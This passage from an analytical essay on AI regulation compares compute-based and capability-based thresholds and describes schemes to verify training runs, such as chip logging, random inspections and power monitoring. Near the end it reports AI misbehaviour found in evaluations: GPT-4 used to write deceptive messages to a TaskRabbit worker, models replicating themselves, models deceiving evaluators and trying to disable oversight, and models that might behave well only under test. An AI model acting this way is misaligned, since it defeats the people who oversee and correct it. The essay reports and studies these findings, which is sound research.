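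The most important reply for compute thresholds is in an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which gives two reasons why the mirage argument did not settle the question. First, people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes or whether the answer to a sum is correct. Second, a researcher who wants to forecast an all-or-nothing result from a smoother measure has to choose the smoother measure in advance, and usually does not know which is right. For example, a wrong answer to a sum could count as closer to success when it is numerically near the truth, or when it results from a single mistake such as multiplying instead of dividing, and the two measures lead to different forecasts.

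I think this is a good reply to the policy conclusion someone might draw from Schaeffer and colleagues, though it does not refute their explanation.

Their model explains the shape of a known curve. To forecast a new one, a regulator would need to know how many steps a dangerous task involves and how reliably a planned AI model will perform each, and nobody has those figures for making a nerve agent. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported a similar objection from other scientists, who said the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can say which measures will jump.

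*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, criticises the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. The score rewards a model for spreading its probabilities sensibly, so a model that always gives each of four options 25 per cent scores better than one that always puts everything on the first option, though neither has learned anything about the questions. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the researchers concluded that some abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss drops below a certain point, even on continuous measures. If they are right, compute matters because it lowers the loss, and a developer who reaches the same loss with less compute gets the same abilities.

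### Why unpredictability hurts both sides

Emergent abilities are a problem for a compute threshold because nobody can predict how many FLOP it will take for a dangerous ability to appear. Models started to pass the Word in Context test at about $10^{24}$ FLOP, but a legislature could have picked that number in advance only by luck.

Emergent abilities are at least as much of a problem for a rule based on predicted capabilities as for one based on compute. A rule based on predicted capabilities would require a developer to forecast, before training, whether the finished model will have a listed ability. The forecast has to be based on smaller models, which by definition lack emergent abilities. The forecaster also has to think of the ability in the first place. In the 2023 post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei stressed that nobody had explicitly trained the models to have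 these abilities and that nobody had tested every possible task.

If instead Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right that abilities improve smoothly under the proper measure, compute would track each ability more closely, which helps the case for a compute threshold. But developers could also forecast abilities from small runs, as OpenAI did with HumanEval, so regulators would have less need of a proxy. The case for compute was therefore strongest if general ability rises predictably but particular abilities do not. Anderljung and colleagues took roughly this position. It suits a threshold used as a filter, which has to find the models most likely to have unexpected abilities without predicting what those abilities will be.

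### How far the correlation reaches

Most of this evidence comes from the largest language models of their day, and compute matters less to AI research in general. In 2023 CSET published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers that asked how much compute limited their work, and most considered talent the more important constraint. This could lend some support to thresholds, because it suggests that a rule aimed at huge training runs would not affect most researchers. It also suggests that progress depends heavily on people and ideas, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

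The bigger change came with reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, it solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, and 83 per cent when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts. The training compute was the same in both cases, so the extra performance came from the compute used to answer. How well a model can perform therefore now depends on both its training compute and how much compute the user can devote to answers.

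Reasoning models also made training compute a less reliable way to rank models by capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. This is an inference from outside evidence, because OpenAI had not published either total. Epoch AI attributed the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model, where extra compute was bringing larger gains than in pre-training. It expected later models to use more compute again.

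The correlation between compute and capability is strongest within a family of models that share a design and training data, where it has held for loss over many orders of magnitude. It is weaker between families from the same period, but large differences in compute still correspond to differences in capability. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP or less did no better than guessing on MMLU, and in all three families the models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better. When the gap is less than a factor of two or three, the model trained with less compute can easily be the more capable one, as happened with Chinchilla and MT-NLG. The correlation is weaker still between models from different years, because algorithms improve. A threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP can therefore help a regulator distinguish the likely capabilities of two models trained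 in the same year with $10^{23}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. It is of very little help in judging which of two models trained with $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is more capable, although the law treats them differently.

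## March 2023: the argument that large training runs are hard to hide

A developer can count its training operations correctly and still report a false number. Advocates of compute thresholds argued that this was not a major worry because a very large training run is hard to hide and its size costs little to check. Both claims can be true, but usually not for the same check. The inexpensive checks rely on somebody's honesty, and the ones that would catch a determined cheat are expensive or don't exist yet.

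How hard the checking is depends on whom the regulator has to trust. It can accept the developer's own report. It can compare the report with the records of the companies that sold the chips or rented them out. Or it can assume that the developer is trying to deceive it, perhaps with a government's help, and look for evidence of what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for this last case. (The title refers to DeepMind's Chinchilla model.)

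### Trusting the developer

Executive Order 14110 relied on companies' own reports, and the AI Act's duties also begin with the developer notifying the Commission. Reporting takes almost no effort, since a developer already knows its parameter count, its number of training tokens and how long its chips ran. A regulator with these figures can estimate the compute once from the model and once from the hardware, then check whether the two estimates roughly agree. This would catch mistakes and careless lies, but not a developer that invented matching token and chip counts.

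Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that self-reports might not always be reliable, because companies had growing incentives to obscure their results. They criticized the executive order and the draft AI Act for lacking practical ways to catch violations, such as random spot checks. Lying is still risky for a large company, because many employees would know the true figure and any of them could report it.

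### Records kept by cloud providers and chip sellers

In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks have to. This was partly meant to close a gap in the export controls, under which a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one over the internet.

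Under the scheme, a cloud provider multiplies the chip-hours on a customer's bill by the chip's peak speed to get the most that the customer can have computed. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 100 days, each peaking at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Its total can't exceed $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, so the provider can rule this customer out without seeing any code or data. For a bigger customer, the provider can't tell from the bill whether a training run crossed the threshold, because the bill doesn't show what the chips were used for. Egan and Heim also point out that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

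They suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models at the time. The provider would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Before a customer crossed it, the provider would check the company's registration, directors and ultimate owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and tell the government about anyone who fitted a high-risk profile. A customer who reached the threshold without being checked would lose access.

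Egan and Heim expected this to be a small burden. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and anyone spending that much has to reserve thousands of chips in advance, usually through a sales team, so the provider already knows who they are. Nearly all other customers stay far below the threshold.

Under the rules that inspired the scheme, American banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their payments to stay under the limit. A developer could split its orders between providers in the same way, and providers who compared customer lists to catch this might breach antitrust law. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to publish guidance on lawful information sharing and to impose serious penalties on providers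 who deliberately broke the rules.

The scheme works best when the developer rents compute from an independent company. Google and Meta run their own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close partnerships with cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted to leave room for the scheme to cover in-house compute, but a company would then be reporting on itself.

Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the idea by requiring providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers. They thought providers could tell, mostly from data they already had, whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job had used. Providers could not tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's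 code and data. The methods for classifying customers' work were also not yet robust against deliberate evasion.

Chip sales also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, so 300,000 untraced chips could do ten such runs at once. Governments could presumably trace more chips, because they can demand sales records that Epoch AI could not see.

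### Checking a party that may cheat

Shavit assumes that a chip owner will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. The owner might be a company answering to its own government, or a government that has signed a treaty with a rival. His example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries with nuclear power are not making weapons. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so inspectors need to find out how the equipment was used as well as where it is.

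His system has three parts, and the first is a log on each chip. A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so developers put a slice of its weights on each chip. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would briefly stop the chip at random moments and copy the slice to the owner's storage. It would also compute a *hash* of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce, and keep the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it stops the owner from substituting a different slice later. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load fake weights before each copy. Chipmakers would have to make chips that run only firmware with the logging function. Nvidia had already used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

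A slice of weights is meaningless by itself, so the owner would also keep a *training transcript*, a record of the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights at intervals. Training again with the same settings and data produces almost exactly the same weights, so following a genuine transcript should reproduce the slice in the snapshot.

Repeating the whole run to check this would take as much computing as the original. Instead, the inspector picks a few stretches of training and repeats only those. For each one, the inspector starts from a saved copy of the weights, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The weights must also match the snapshot at the point where it was taken, for the slice it covers. Owners would not want to hand over their data or weights, so Shavit proposes running the test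 on a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The inspector would learn only whether the transcript passed and whether the run it describes obeyed the rules.

The third part is a directory of chips and their owners. Without it, a developer could evade inspection by training on chips that inspectors didn't know about. The directory relies on the concentrated supply chain, one of the four properties that made compute attractive to regulate. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient AI training. An international body would count their output, track each chip to its first buyer and record every resale.

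Inspectors would still have to handle some of the chips. Security experts generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but doing so usually damages the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. The inspector would read the stored hashes, look for signs of tampering and check the serial number, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. Owners who didn't want foreign inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

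### How many chips to inspect

A large run uses many chips, and the inspector has to find only one of them. Shavit calculates how many chips to pick at random in each monitoring period:

$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \times \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \left(1-e^{-fT_m}\right) \times \frac{H}{aTC}$$

Here $s$ is the number of chips to inspect, $p$ the desired probability of catching the run, and $H$ the minimum compute for a large run. Each chip performs $a$ FLOP per day, the run lasts $T$ days, and the owner has $C$ chips. The run therefore needs $H/aT$ chips, and dividing by $C$ gives the share of the owner's chips used in it. Each chip takes an average of $f$ snapshots per day, and $1-e^{-fT_m}$ is the probability that it takes at least one during a monitoring period of $T_m$ days. Multiplying this probability by the share gives $q$, the chance that a chip picked at random took part in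 the run and holds a snapshot of it.

One of his examples is an imagined version of Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters, trained with $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, almost exactly the threshold the EU later adopted. At an H100's peak speed, which he takes as $10^{15}$ operations per second, a 30-day run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one by the end. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, the formula gives 62 inspections a month, or about 760 a year, while his own table gives 771. The figures below are his and use the same assumptions.

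| Run to catch | Training compute (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion parameters | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 60 | 6,020 |
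| Chinchilla with 10 trillion parameters | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ | too few chips for the run | 58 |

A simpler case shows why so few inspections can be enough. Suppose a run used 10 per cent of an owner's chips and each of them holds a snapshot. A chip picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being innocent. The chance that 44 chips in a row are all innocent is

$$0.9^{44} \approx 0.0097$$

so 44 inspections find the run with about 99 per cent probability. It makes almost no difference whether the owner has ten thousand chips or ten million. What matters is the share. If the run used 1 per cent of the chips, the inspector would need 459 for the same confidence, and at 0.1 per cent about 4,600. An owner with a million chips who trained a model at $10^{26}$ FLOP over 100 days would use about 2.9 per cent of them, and 157 inspections would do.

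An owner might try to avoid detection by training on a smaller share of its chips for longer. The run would then last through more rounds of inspection, and Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent even for a run 100 times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a joint run. To address this, Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which requires many more inspections.

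Runs just above the threshold $H$ can also escape detection, because a snapshot proves nothing if the chip took it before the run reached $H$. The formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least $2H$. A regulator can deal with this by setting $H$ at half the legal limit.

To find out whether the whole world could be monitored this way, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. That would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one person can inspect 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 470 inspectors would be needed if all the chips were as fast as he assumed. Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP would then reduce that number to about 47.

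That is cheap by the standards of arms control, but it covers only the visits. It excludes the new firmware, the directory, the trusted chips, the storage for transcripts (one full copy of the weights can take terabytes) and the computing needed to test the transcripts.

### What the scheme could not do

Shavit called his paper a high-level design with open problems, the hardest of which was verifying the training transcript. Earlier researchers had developed a similar test, called proof-of-learning, so that a developer could prove it had trained a model, but others had found ways to fool it. An inspector faces a stronger opponent, because a cheating owner has the genuine transcript to work from and may spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. Shavit hoped inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheat would have to commit to a transcript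 without knowing how it would be tested.

He also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Until somebody finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

The system would have other limits even if every part worked. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. These chips set a lower bound on the size of run that the system could detect, though Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips got faster. The system would miss small runs, including the fine-tuning of existing models, although he accepted that small models could do substantial harm. Once somebody had trained a forbidden model, they could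 copy its weights without leaving a trace and run it on consumer hardware. The approach also depends on the most dangerous models continuing to need large-scale training, and he reported "intense disagreement" among researchers about whether they would.

Developers can also spread training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists progress in this kind of distributed training as one of the core difficulties for verification.

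Shavit's paper doesn't by itself show that laws should define models by compute, though it is sometimes a natural citation for that view. An inspector with a genuine transcript has the training data, the settings and the finished model, so they can check more than total compute. Shavit's other examples include whether the data contained code for breaking into computers, how much of the training used reinforcement learning, and whether the model exceeds an agreed score on a benchmark. He also describes rules that combine these checks, such as a cap on benchmark performance for models trained on code using more than a certain number of FLOP. A government that preferred a capability threshold could use the same inspections to enforce it.

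Under Shavit's proposal, a random sample of chips is likely to reveal only training runs that use a noticeable share of someone's chips. A government that wants rules it can enforce against cheats therefore has a reason to limit them to large runs, even when the rules themselves concern data or capabilities. This supports using compute to decide which runs to regulate, but it doesn't help to set the threshold. Shavit thought that thresholds should depend on the resulting capabilities, which scaling laws could not yet reliably predict.

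### Verification research in 2025 and 2026

By the mid-2020s, verification had become a research field of its own. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argued that inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared computing is what the country claims and that it has no large undeclared computing. They identified six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The last three need little new technology. The researchers expected that a country could evade the first three until there was much more research and testing.

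Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar view in November 2024, saying that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. They thought physical inspections could often stand in for missing technology if governments allowed them. To check a compute threshold, they described a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the data centre shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. This system doesn't need a snapshot from every chip, provided there is a way to test the entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, found that treaty proposals still depended on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including on-chip compute metering, so chips could not yet reliably record how much computation they had done.

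Some newer work avoids trusting the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence for later checks. Other researchers measure electricity use, which rises and falls during training as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the power use of a whole building. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale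 tests, that disguise required between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

These results came from simulated data centres, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used real measurements, though only 23.4 hours of them. He recorded the current flowing to a chip during permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

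Neither method counts operations. An inspector would learn that certain chips were training and for how long, but not how many models they trained. Like a cloud bill, this information gives an upper limit on the chips' compute.

Undeclared chips are still harder to monitor than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that if dangerous models came to need less compute, inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones, but finding hidden data centres would become intractable, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a facility of that size takes 29 days to perform $10^{25}$ FLOP, the European threshold, and about 290 days to perform $10^{26}$, the American one. A developer who used a smaller facility to avoid detection would need at least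 that long. Inspectors would also have to work out which of the visible facilities were used for AI. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and only a minority of them held AI chips.

Governments would also have to agree on how much certainty they want. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examined what the two countries could learn from their past cooperation. *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, describes a discouraging precedent, the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a formula, and inspections could also be used for spying. The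 treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

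## May 2023: the case for a capability definition instead

Shavit's inspection scheme of March 2023 could have enforced a limit on compute, data or capability, and he left the choice to governments. The best-known demand for a limit came the same month in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories, who now number about 31,800, asked every AI developer to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the companies refused, but they didn't say how to measure power.

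A developer about to start a training run had no finished model to compare with GPT-4, so it could not have known whether the pause applied to it. Critics immediately objected to this. The institute's staff replied nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that most researchers considered total training computation a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The same page described the letter as a call to pause models "larger than GPT-4". The staff had started from capability but switched to compute when asked for a definition. They gave no number for the threshold, which would have been hard to set because OpenAI had just withheld GPT-4's training compute from its technical report.

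### Altman's answer to Senator Ossoff

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In his opening statement he suggested that the government might require licences and testing for models above "a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix 2023, rush transcript in *Transcript*). Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia later pointed out that any such law would need a section defining what it covered, and asked Altman to attempt a definition.

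Altman first said he wanted regulation to leave alone small companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale. He then described two ways to decide which systems should need a licence. The easier one, though he wasn't sure it was the best, was a compute threshold, which would have to change as researchers discovered more efficient algorithms. He said he would prefer to define "some capability thresholds", which would be harder but more accurate. Congress would decide which capabilities mattered, and a model that had them would need a licence.

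Ossoff asked Altman which abilities he had in mind. Altman wanted to send an answer later, but he gave two examples when Ossoff pressed him. One was a model that can persuade or manipulate people, changing what they do or believe. The other was a model that could help create novel biological agents.

The persuasion example shows how hard a capability definition would be to draft. Altman told Ossoff a few minutes later that existing systems could already influence people "in obvious and in very nuanced ways", but he had told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that he did not want licences for what models could do at the time. These views are consistent only if the law specifies how persuasive a model must be, and he offered no scale for measuring that. Some threshold would be needed, since advertisements and good novels also change people's beliefs. The biological example is better because few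 people would object to setting a limit there, but a legislator would still have to decide how much help counts, since even a search engine helps a little.

The other two witnesses proposed different approaches. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hirono doubted that this would work for a general-purpose tool, because the same model can write a joke or help with a fraud. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, leaned towards something like the US drug regulator, with developers arguing to outside scientists that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. That would also involve examining capability, but the developer would have to make the case for safety.

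Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about future systems far more capable than any that existed. They thought the world would eventually need an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any project above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". They did not say which measure would decide, but wrote that tracking compute and energy use gave them some hope that such an authority could work in practice. They mentioned only capability when describing what to leave unregulated, writing that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits.

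The post also suggested that governments and companies might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. An earlier OpenAI statement, which the pause letter quoted with approval, had proposed limiting the growth of compute used to create new models. Regulators could check a compute limit with the records and inspections that Shavit and others were designing. To check a limit on capability growth, they would need a general scale of capability, and OpenAI did not propose one.

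### Why capability is the better definition in principle

The simplest argument for a capability threshold is that it is based directly on what legislators fear. Training compute affects risk only by reducing a model's prediction error, which in turn increases its ability. A definition based on ability doesn't depend on either of those steps. A model that can write working attacks on hospital computers is dangerous however the developer made it.

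A capability definition also lasts longer. Suppose a law covers any model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and exploit them. It applies equally to a developer who needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to build such a model and to one who managed it a few years later with a hundredth of that. Altman accepted that a compute threshold would need regular revision for exactly this reason. (The tests behind a capability definition do wear out, since harder tests are needed for better models, but the legal definition can stay the same while testers replace them.)

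A capability threshold would also exempt large models that pose no danger. A model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP on weather records would cross the American compute threshold without being able to help anyone build a weapon. A compute threshold set for frontier language models would also miss small models that are dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's staff cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model designed to generate medicines could propose novel biochemical weapons.

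Finally, knowing what a model can do helps a regulator decide what to do next. If testers discover that a model can break into computer networks, the developer might restrict who can use it or guard its parameters more closely against theft. Knowing only that training used $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP doesn't help with that decision. A compute threshold leads to "and then we do X", as Heim said of his own work, and somebody else has to supply the X.

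### What testers could do in May 2023

The most detailed plan for measuring dangerous abilities came out in the same month as Altman's testimony. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) called for developers to test whether a model *could* cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whether it had a tendency to do so. The team included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also included Markus Anderljung, who two months later led the best-known proposal to use compute, as well as Whittlestone and Clark, so the supporters of the two approaches overlapped.

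Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. They listed nine abilities to look for, which the table shows alongside the early tests they reported.

| Ability | What the model could do | Early tests reported |
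|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in software and write code to exploit them | OpenAI and outside testers, on GPT-4 |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what to conceal | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't | A game in development at Google DeepMind |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain influence among many competing actors | None |
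| Weapons acquisition | Obtain existing weapons or help build new ones | OpenAI and outside testers, on GPT-4's ability to buy certain chemicals |
| Long-horizon planning | Make and adapt plans with many dependent steps | None |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or adapt existing ones for dangerous tasks | None |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use | None |
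| Self-proliferation | Escape its computer system, earn money and run copies of itself | ARC Evals, on GPT-4 and Claude |

Both of Altman's examples are on the list, but the tests behind them were rudimentary. In the DeepMind game "Make-me-say", a model tries to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. A model that does well at this has some skill at manipulation, but nobody knew what score would mean it could swing an election. The test on buying chemicals covered only one step in making a weapon.

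ARC Evals, a testing team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had gone furthest. Before OpenAI and Anthropic widely released GPT-4 and Claude, it tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. During the GPT-4 test, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The messages were meant to get the worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. This showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie, though people were running the experiment.

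Testers in 2023 could sometimes show that a model had a worrying capability, but they could not place models on an agreed scale, which a legal threshold requires. Shevlane and colleagues said that very few existing evaluations were aimed at extreme risks and that the network of outside auditors was underdeveloped. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed the danger of trusting the results too much among its limits.

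### The reply from the advocates of compute

A model's capabilities can't be tested before the model exists. Shevlane and colleagues partly addressed this by proposing that developers start evaluating before the main training run. A developer would examine its previous models and small experimental ones, forecast the larger model's abilities, and repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results were alarming, it would delay or pause the run. But they admitted that some abilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes the forecast much harder. One remedy they suggested for a developer who wasn't confident of training a safe model was to train a smaller one, so their plan for governing by capability also used scale as a control.

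In the June 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim distinguished between licences to train a model and licences to release one. A training licence has to apply to the developer, rather like a driving licence, because "the model never exists" at that stage. For a release licence, a government can examine the finished model and decide whether it is safe enough. Capability thresholds therefore suit rules on release, while rules on training need a criterion known in advance. Anderljung and colleagues argued for using compute on this ground in July 2023, after comparing several ways of defining frontier models.

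The next difficulty is that a failed attempt to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. Some of this is chance. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 1 attempt out of 100, and testers try 50 times. The probability that they never see it succeed is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.6$$

so the model would pass the test more often than not. Someone who can recognise a success and is willing to try 1,000 times would almost certainly get one. Testers can make more attempts, of course, but many dangerous tasks take days and an expert's time to judge.

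A model's measured abilities depend on technique at least as much as on luck. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that *chain-of-thought prompting*, which has the model work through a problem in steps, significantly improved its performance. Anyone who had certified GPT-3's abilities at release would have understated them, although the model itself had not changed. Heim thought ChatGPT had also become more powerful since its release, "not because OpenAI changed something", but because people had learned how to use it and had connected it to other tools. At the Senate hearing, Marcus worried about Auto-GPT, open-source software that gives such a model access to the internet and to source code. A regulator using a capability threshold would have to decide whether to test a model alone or with every tool that a user might attach, including tools that don't exist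 yet.

Shevlane and colleagues also raised the more speculative problem that a model able to tell when it is being tested could behave well only during the test. They wanted evaluations that could eventually rule this out, but did not claim to have any.

This is a serious weakness in any capability threshold, but compute thresholds share part of it. New prompting methods and tools make a model more dangerous without adding to its training compute, so a FLOP count doesn't detect them either. However, a compute threshold could have put the model under scrutiny from the start, before anyone knew what it could do. Under a capability threshold, the developer of a model that passed its test would have no duties until somebody tested it again.

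Companies could also dispute the results of a capability test. A FLOP total can be disputed too, for example over whether to include fine-tuning, but a developer can challenge a capability test on the choice of tasks, the amount of help that testers gave the model, the pass mark and whether the laboratory task resembles the real danger. The developer would also have an advantage in such a dispute. Shevlane and colleagues considered a company's own staff irreplaceable as evaluators because they know the model's design and have fuller access to it than outsiders, but their employer would need a licence if the test found the model dangerous.

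Companies might also train a model to do well on the official test without making it safer. Shevlane and colleagues compared this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker's diesel engines ran cleaner during official tests than on the road. They proposed that developers and auditors keep some tests private. That makes cheating harder, but a company then can't check for itself whether a law applies to it.

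A pure capability threshold is also hard to reconcile with Altman's wish to spare start-ups and researchers. If capability alone decides who is covered, every developer has to test its models to find out whether it is exempt. A small company would then need the biology and security experts that the exemption is meant to let it do without. Lawmakers could tell regulators to test only models that look likely to be dangerous, but regulators would need a quick way to pick them, and in 2023 the obvious candidate was compute.

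### What Heim conceded

Heim argued for compute, but he did not defend it as a measure of danger. He called it "a blunt tool" several times in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, and said he would never claim it was a silver bullet. He had heard people describe compute governance as a complete solution to AI governance, but had come to see it as a component that other people's proposals could use. He also accepted that compute governance depends on large models staying expensive. If an improvement on the Transformer let everyone train a GPT-4 on a smartphone, he would have a hard time governing such systems at all.

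He said a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP sounded dangerous to him because he had in mind a particular model of about that size and knew what it could do. He doubted that many other people would react the same way, and thought it was far easier to make claims about danger once a system existed. On this account, a compute threshold depends on judgments about capability. Someone has to look at what existing models can do, note how much compute went into them, and set the threshold accordingly. The threshold will be wrong if the relationship between compute and capability has changed since then.

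Heim still preferred compute because governments had "a hard time directly saying which capabilities are dangerous or not". I think that was a fair description of 2023, when the most developed proposal was a list of nine abilities and a handful of experiments. But he was describing the state of testing, which could improve.

### Better tests, and a law that uses one

Capability testing did improve. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing of AI agents, researchers tested Google's Gemini models in 2024 for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, reasoning about themselves, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate themselves. Another group found that frontier models could strategically deceive their evaluators and try to disable oversight, which Shevlane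 and colleagues had raised only as a possibility. *ANCHOR* criticises all this work for testing one ability at a time in researcher-designed scenarios.

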